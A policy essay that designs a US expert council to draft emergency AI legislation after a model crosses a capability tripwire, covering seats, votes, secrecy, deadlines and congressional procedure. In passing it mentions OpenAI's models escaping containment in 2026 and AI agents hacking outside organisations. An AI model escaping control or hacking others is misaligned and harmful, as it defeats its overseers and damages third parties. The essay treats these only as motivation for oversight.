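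Several experts who appear independent may depend on the same foundation for funding. The UN's limit of two members per employer would not prevent this, so the council should apply a similar limit to funders. No more than two voting members should receive a substantial part of their income or research budget from any one source.

The council needs a separate rule for party balance. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes a commission whose seats would be divided roughly equally between the parties, with a separate scientific group to advise on thresholds. Because the commissioners would run a regulator, the president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them. For an advisory council, more people or institutions can share in choosing the members.

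### Allotting 13 seats

The council below has 11 voting members, plus two non-voting members from AI developers. The Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, already appoints the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments. By law, people who provide or manage Medicare services cannot form a majority of that commission.

| Seat | Number | Who appoints | Vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation | 2 | Comptroller General | Yes |
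| The particular danger | 2 | President of the National Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| Legislative drafting | 1 | Speaker of the House | Yes |
| Economics | 1 | Senate majority leader | Yes |
| Civil liberties | 1 | House minority leader | Yes |
| Businesses and hospitals that rely on AI | 1 | Senate minority leader | Yes |
| Security | 1 | Secretary of Commerce | Yes |
| Workers | 1 | Comptroller General | Yes |
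| Emergency and public health services | 1 | President of the National Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| Large AI developers | 1 | The large developers | No |
| Small and open-model developers | 1 | The small developers | No |

Suppose an ordinary recommendation needs six of the 11 votes, and a recommendation to extend a halt needs eight. Six members could then block an ordinary recommendation, and four could block an extension.

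No appointer chooses more than three voting members. Each party's leaders in Congress choose two, and the president's party gets a third member through the Commerce Secretary. So neither party nor any single appointer could carry or block either kind of vote alone.

The members most likely to worry about the cost of a halt are the economist, the workers' representative and the representative of businesses and hospitals. In this design, their three votes are one too few to block an extension, so they would have to persuade another member. If the two developers could also vote, there would be 13 voters, and a two-thirds majority would need nine. The three members and the developers would then have five votes, exactly enough to block an extension without persuading anyone else.

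The evaluators, the experts in the danger and the security expert together have five votes. They would need only one more vote to pass an ordinary recommendation and three more to pass an extension. They could also block an extension if they thought the danger had passed, which seems reasonable because they would know the most about it. The limit on funders matters most for this group, because without it one foundation could fund four of the five and so have influence over enough votes to block an extension.

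These sums assume that members vote according to their seats, which they often won't. An economist may fear a catastrophe more than a virologist does, and appointers will look for candidates who share their views. Publishing each candidate's financial interests and past statements on AI regulation would at least make such choices easier to see.

Members should serve a single four-year term, with about a quarter of the seats changing each year. The EU's renewable two-year terms let the Commission drop experts who annoy it, although they also make it easier to bring in new knowledge. The experts on a particular danger could serve for as long as their tripwire is under review. Each voting member should have an alternate with the same expertise, because when eight votes are always required, stepping aside over a conflict of interest has the same effect as voting no.

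All members not employed in the industry should receive a salary. If service is unpaid, it will be easiest for people whose companies, foundations or universities cover their wages, and a trade unionist or emergency planner may have to decline. The EU pays its experts only for particular tasks that its AI Office requests.

Finally, the law should fill empty seats automatically, since a president and congressional leaders left Medicare's payment board without any members. If an appointer has not chosen anyone within 60 days, the GAO could draw a name at random from a published reserve list for that seat. This would not give any other appointer an extra vote, and a party could not stop the council from meeting by refusing to take part.

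## How the council should work and how lawmakers must answer it

The council should write most of its bill before any developer crosses the tripwire, and only revise it afterwards. If it began drafting on the day of a crossing, it would almost certainly miss the 45-day vote in the model clause. The US commissions that chose which military bases to close usually deliberated for four months, and they started from a list drawn up by the Defense Department. The department could have spent up to four years on the analysis behind that list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*.

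### Drafting before the crossing

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked in roughly this way. It sent Congress recommendations several times during 2020, while committees were working on the annual defence bill, and its final report of March 2021 came with draft legislative text. Committee staff could copy that text into the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Many of the commission's proposals became law, but there seems to be no reliable count of what share did.

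The advisory council could keep one bill ready for each tripwire. It would write in advance the parts that hardly depend on the details of the crossing, such as penalties, appeals and funding. It would leave blanks for which models the law restricts, for how long, and which safeguards would end the restriction. Before a tripwire is crossed, Congress's lawyers could check the wording, committees could hold hearings on the bill, and the Congressional Budget Office could estimate its cost, all without time pressure. After a crossing, the council would fill in the blanks and mark every change, so members of Congress would have only a few new pages to read.

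Baird would give a congressional commission six months to produce its first report, and that is also a reasonable deadline for the first draft. The council should then revise each bill every six months, because time horizons roughly triple over that period at the current pace.

A draft written early may fit the wrong crisis. A bill about biological weapons would have been little help when OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026. Early drafting also gives companies longer to lobby while few voters are paying attention. But waiting for a crisis means writing the law in a hurry. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many members of Congress had almost no time to read the final text before voting.

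### Mandate and meetings

The council's mandate should be to recommend laws to address a danger, not to help apply a particular statute. The EU's scientific panel supports enforcement of the AI Act, so any gap in the act also limits the panel. That mandate may already be too narrow. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment.

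The council should be able to propose rules for models in testing or internal use and to recommend changes to the tripwire. It should not decide whether a developer has crossed the tripwire, which is the certifier's job, or take up unrelated questions such as copyright.

The council should convene automatically within two days of a certified crossing. Any four voting members, or the leaders of either party in Congress, should also be able to call a meeting. At the World Health Organization (WHO), only the Director-General can convene the Emergency Committee that advises on outbreaks.

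The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 US law on groups that advise the president and federal agencies, gives similar control to a federal official, who must call or approve every meeting. If that rule applied to the council, a president who disliked its likely advice could keep it from meeting.

### Access to secret evidence

The EU's panel can ask for a company's confidential information, but the procedure is slow. The member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) and must show that the task would be impossible without the information. The European Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide and may refuse. If it agrees, only the member in charge and up to two colleagues may see the material, for a limited time.

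These limits protect trade secrets, but they would not suit a council that has to finish in two weeks. Every voting member should receive the certifier's complete file on the day of the finding. Security clearances can take months, so members need them when they join.

The council also needs someone to check the evidence in its file. In January 2020, WHO's committee relied largely on what officials from the affected countries told it. The base-closure commissions were better placed because the GAO reviewed and certified the Defense Department's data. The 2005 commission still concluded that the department had "vastly overestimated" its savings. Since the GAO would also do the council's research, its staff could check the certifier's figures in the same way.

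The Federal Advisory Committee Act has useful rules on openness and balance. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the law creating it must guard against improper influence from special interests or from whoever appoints the members. Committees must announce their meetings, hold them in public, keep minutes and release their papers. To close a meeting, the head of the agency must give written reasons that fit a listed exemption, such as classified information or trade secrets.

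The act generally does not cover a body that advises only Congress, but the boundary can be unclear. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised both Congress and the president, and it met in private until a federal judge ruled in June 2020 that the act applied to it. A tripwire law should state in advance whether the act applies to the council. It could copy the act's rules on balance and openness but leave out the requirement that an official approve meetings. It would also need a shorter notice period, because committees must normally announce a meeting 15 days ahead and the council would have less time than that to finish its work.

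To limit secrecy, the council should close only the part of a meeting that deals with protected material and publish a summary within a week. The public version should always include the range of the certifier's estimate, the standard of proof and the result of each vote. A company that wants to hide more should have to persuade the Comptroller General that publication would do specific harm. This openness may let some useful details about dangerous capabilities get out by mistake.

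### Voting on more than yes or no

In January 2020, WHO's Emergency Committee had to advise whether the new coronavirus was a "public health emergency of international concern", the only formal alarm the organisation had. The committee met on 22 January and again the next day, after China announced it was closing public transport in Wuhan, but could not agree at either meeting. WHO (2020) recorded that several members thought it too early for an alarm of such a "restrictive and binary nature". All of them accepted that the situation was urgent, but they could not recommend anything between an emergency and no emergency, so they asked WHO to consider an intermediate level.

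A week later the committee advised WHO to declare an emergency, and the Director-General did so. By then confirmed cases in China had risen from 557 to 7,736, according to a timeline by the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable (2020), though wider testing explains part of the rise. The committee again asked WHO to look into an intermediate level of alarm. In 2024 governments instead agreed on a second level above the existing alarm.

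The week's delay in making the declaration probably did less harm than governments' inaction afterwards. The declaration obliged them to do very little, and the independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. An intermediate level of alert might have helped the committee agree sooner, but governments could have ignored that too.

The council can avoid the committee's problem by voting on a range of responses. Suppose that, after a crossing, three of its 11 voting members want no new law, four want stronger safeguards and four want to extend the halt. A yes-or-no vote on the halt fails by seven to four, and Congress learns only that the experts disagree. If each member instead names the strictest response they would support, eight of the 11 support at least stronger safeguards, provided that those who want a halt would accept safeguards as second best.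 The council should then recommend the strictest response that has enough votes, with six needed for safeguards and eight for extending a halt.

These thresholds count every seat, including those of absent members. The EU's panel applies the same rule to a *qualified alert*, its formal warning about a dangerous model. An alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 of 60, so if only 40 take part, 78% of them have to agree. The panel's rules of procedure may allow decisions by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object. That would suit the council's routine revisions but not a recommendation to extend a halt.

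The quorum should be eight, the number needed to extend a halt. A quorum requirement can disable a body for years if nobody fills its seats. The US board that hears appeals from federal employees lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up. Alternates and the random draw from a reserve list should prevent this. An odd number of members also makes deadlock less likely. The base-closure commission of 2005 had nine members instead of eight for this reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2006).

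### Reasons and dissents

The council should publish each member's vote and reasons, and let dissenters publish their own draft of the disputed clause. The WHO statement of January 2020 mentioned "divergent views" but not how many members had disagreed.

Secrecy about the advisers themselves is worse. WHO withheld the names of its Emergency Committee's members until the 2009–2010 swine flu pandemic was over, to protect them from pressure. In June 2010, while the names were still secret, a *BMJ* investigation reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had received money from companies that made flu drugs. Publishing the names earlier would have given critics less reason to suspect a cover-up, though it would not have removed the conflicts.

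WHO later became more open. In July 2022 it disclosed that its committee on mpox had opposed declaring an emergency by about nine votes to six, and the Director-General declared one anyway. From the count, the public could see that he had overruled a narrow majority rather than a united committee. Publishing the council's vote counts would likewise help members of Congress decide how much weight to give its advice. It would also expose council members to more lobbying and perhaps harassment, and some good candidates would decline to serve.

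### Deadlines

The panel may issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert lets the European Commission use its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model and request safety measures. The AI Office must process the alert within two weeks and either act on it or close it. But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, so a reluctant office could use these requests to delay.

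There is little evidence yet on how well alerts work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after its special meeting in October 2026, the panel contributed questions about loss of control for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether each one affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission's account does not mention any qualified alert.

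The council should have 14 days to publish its revised bill. If it misses the deadline, its latest prepared bill should go to Congress unchanged, with cautious default values in the blanks. Council members who dislike those values would then have a reason to finish on time. Asterisk describes a similar rule in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would let a whistleblower go straight to a federal court if the Labor Department does not decide the case within 180 days.

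Two weeks is short even for experts who already know the subject. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the escape of OpenAI's models on 21 September 2026, about two months after the incident became public, and released an unedited version so that world leaders would have it at the General Assembly. The panel's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, and it does not treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as reassurance. The council could use the same format, but it would need to have most of the analysis ready beforehand.

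### Staff, dismissal and expiry

The EU panel gets its secretariat from the AI Office and the Commission's research centre, so it depends on the office it advises. The council should have its own staff within the GAO. Fifteen staff at $220,000 each, including overheads, would cost $3.3 million a year, and 11 part-time members at $100,000 each would add $1.1 million. With secure rooms and outside experts, the total might reach $6 million, about what supporters of the old Office of Technology Assessment have requested to revive it. Congress should fund the council for several years at once, because it abolished that office just by ending its funding.

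Members also need protection from dismissal. In June 2025 the US health secretary removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. The EU's rules let the Commission end the appointment of an expert who resigns or no longer meets the conditions on independence and confidentiality, but not one who gives unwelcome advice. A tripwire law should have a similar list of grounds and require the Comptroller General to confirm that one applies. This would make it hard to remove a member who is lazy or out of date, though the four-year term limits the damage.

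Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee ends after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets a different period. Two years is too short for a council whose members serve four-year terms. Eight years would allow two full terms and still force Congress to decide whether the council had been useful. If a halt order were in force on the expiry date, the council should continue until the order ended.

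### Making lawmakers answer

Britain's Climate Change Committee advises the government on cutting emissions and reports to Parliament every year. The government must reply, and it published a response to the committee's 43 recommendations of 2025 (UK Government's *Progress in reducing emissions*). The Scottish Government (2026) has a similar duty and replies to each recommendation. British ministers must also publish their reasons if they depart from the committee's recommended level for a carbon budget, which is a limit on emissions over five years.

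In *Progress in reducing emissions* (June 2026), the Climate Change Committee graded progress on its 43 recommendations. It found good progress on eight, moderate progress on 13, too little on 17 and none on four, and it was too early to judge the last one. The share with good or moderate progress was therefore 49%, compared with 75% in Wales (12 of 16), 56% in Scotland (10 of 18) and 22% in Northern Ireland (4 of 18), whose governments the committee also advises. These are the committee's own grades, and a government may make progress for reasons unrelated to the advice.

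The committee has had more success when it asks for a single decision. Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* reports that the government accepted the committee's recommended carbon budget for 2038–2042 and Parliament approved it. Accepting a distant target is easier than paying for heat pumps now, but a council that sends Congress one bill is still likely to get a clearer answer than one that sends 43 recommendations.

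A government that has to reply to advice can still reject it. In *'We have to be realistic'*, Holder describes a British government that rejected advice because it did not want to force families into costly changes. That is a legitimate political choice if the government has another way to reach the target. The Climate Change Committee says it welcomes different policies that cut emissions by as much, but it found that ministers had proposed none in many areas. A tripwire law should require the Commerce Secretary to reply within a week and, if rejecting the council's bill, to explain what else would reduce the danger.

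The base-closure commissions had much more influence. Each commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days, and all five lists between 1988 and 2005 took effect. The commissions made their own judgments about what the Defense Department wanted. In 2005, the commission accepted 164 of the department's 190 recommendations (86%), 45 of them with amendments, and rejected or significantly changed the rest. Representative Ray LaHood's resolution to reject that list (U.S. House of Representatives, 2005) failed in the House by 324 votes to 85.

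Congress could not safely let the council's bill take effect by default, as the base-closure list did. The base-closure law directed a government department to manage its own property, and the president had to approve the list. The AI bill would impose new duties on private companies, and party leaders in Congress would choose some of the people who wrote it. Under the constitutional rules on lawmaking and appointments, such a bill needs an affirmative vote. Congress can still vote on the bill as a whole package, as it did with the base-closure list. That rule stopped members from removing their local bases from the list, and it would stop them from exempting companies in their own states from the AI bill.

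The base-closure procedure has proved hard to repeat. Its legal authority expired in April 2006, and the Defense Department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017 without success. Members of Congress may be reluctant to revive a procedure they know will force them to accept painful decisions.

### The democratic objection

Elected politicians are supposed to decide how much risk a country accepts and what it gives up to reduce it. If unelected experts write the only bill that Congress may vote on, they can move the result towards their own preferences. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this power in 1978.

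Suppose we measure the strictness of a law from 0 to 10. If Congress passes nothing, the halt ends and the strictness is 0. The member with the deciding vote prefers 4. If the council offers a bill at 7 and allows no amendments, that member votes for it, because 7 is three points too strict but 0 is four points too lax. The council could get any bill below 8 passed this way, so the law could be almost twice as strict as the deciding member wanted.

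Congress can protect itself by allowing one substitute. The responsible committee in the first chamber to vote could offer its own complete bill, and the chamber would choose between that and the council's bill before the final vote. A substitute at 4 would beat the council's bill at 7. The second chamber would then vote on whatever the first had passed. This adds a few days and gives the first committee some of the power the council loses, so the chambers should take turns going first. Companies could also lobby for a weak substitute, but it would replace the council's bill only if a majority preferred it.

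### How a council fails

| Failure | How it shows | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty seats | Fewer than eight members can vote | Alternates, and a random draw from a reserve list | Some members may be less qualified or less willing |
| Capture | Drafts repeat a lobby's wording, or votes follow members' funders | Published interests, votes and meetings with lobbyists | Less frank discussion and fewer candidates |
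| Deadlock | The council reports only that its members disagree | Votes on a range of responses, and a prepared bill if it misses the deadline | Congress may get a compromise that few members like |
| Alarms that lose credibility | Committees stop holding hearings after a finding | Published probabilities that people can check later | Members may choose safe forecasts to protect their records |
| Ignored advice | Replies are late or offer no alternative | A deadline for the reply and a recorded vote | Congress has less time for other business |

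The EU's panel shows that an advisory body's seats can stay empty even when nobody opposes it. The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025 but did not appoint its members until June 2026, ten months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The council should therefore have its members in place before any tripwire takes effect.

Appointments can also damage trust from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* notes that the Defense Secretary chose the members of the first base-closure commission, and that the commission drew complaints of partisanship. For later rounds, the president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent.

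Capture is hard to prove from votes alone. A member who voted at random would side with the companies in all five of five votes about 3% of the time. In a council of 11 such members, the chance that at least one would do so is 29%. A suspicious record is reason to look at a member's finances and contacts, but not enough reason to dismiss them.

False alarms are similarly easy to misread. If the council warns five times of a 20% chance of serious danger, and is right about the odds each time, there is still a 33% chance that none of the five dangers occurs (0.8^5), and critics would call all five warnings mistakes. Publishing the 20% beforehand lets the council answer them, and over many forecasts it lets outsiders check whether dangers occur about as often as the council predicts.

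### From crossing to final vote

The timetable below assumes that the Commerce Secretary orders a halt on the day the certifier publishes its finding. The days are calendar days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The certifier publishes its finding, and the council receives the full file |
| 2 | The council meets |
| 3–9 | It questions the certifier, the developer and people who depend on the model |
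| 14 | It publishes the revised bill, with votes and dissents |
| 21 | The Secretary replies, and the committee finishes its hearing and any substitute |
| 33 | The first chamber votes |
| 45 | The second chamber votes on the same text |
| 57 | Last day for the president to sign or veto the bill |
| 60 | The first halt order ends unless the Secretary renews it |

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or at most 12 calendar days. If a bill passes on day 45, the president must therefore act by day 57, three days before the first halt order ends. If the president vetoes the bill, the Secretary can renew the order once, and Congress has until day 120 to override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

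The law should set deadlines in calendar days because other ways of counting can make them much longer. *DOD to begin BRAC closures, realignments* (Miles, 2005) reports that the president sent the base-closure list to Congress on 15 September 2005 and that it took effect on 9 November. Congress's 45-day period lasted 55 calendar days because the count left out long recesses. An August recess could add more than a month, by which time the first halt order would have ended. Instead of pausing the count during a recess, the law should require leaders to recall their members.

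If the Secretary does not order a halt, Congress could have longer to vote on the council's bill. The automatic testing and security duties last 12 months, so Congress could take six months and still finish well before they expire.

An ordinary bill might take 24 months. The EU's AI Act took about 38, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its adoption in June 2024. At the current pace, time horizons grow by about a third in 45 days and about a hundredfold in 24 months. This comparison makes the council look a little faster than it is, because it leaves out the months of drafting and hearings before a tripwire is crossed. But the council does that work while the danger is still some way off, whereas a committee writing an ordinary bill would have to do it after the crossing.

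No legislature has tried this whole sequence. Either chamber of Congress can change its own rules to escape the deadline, as the House did when it suspended the fast procedures for Medicare. The law should require a recorded vote on any motion to suspend the timetable, so that voters can see who chose to let a halt end without a decision. A later majority could waive that requirement too, but it would have to do so in public.
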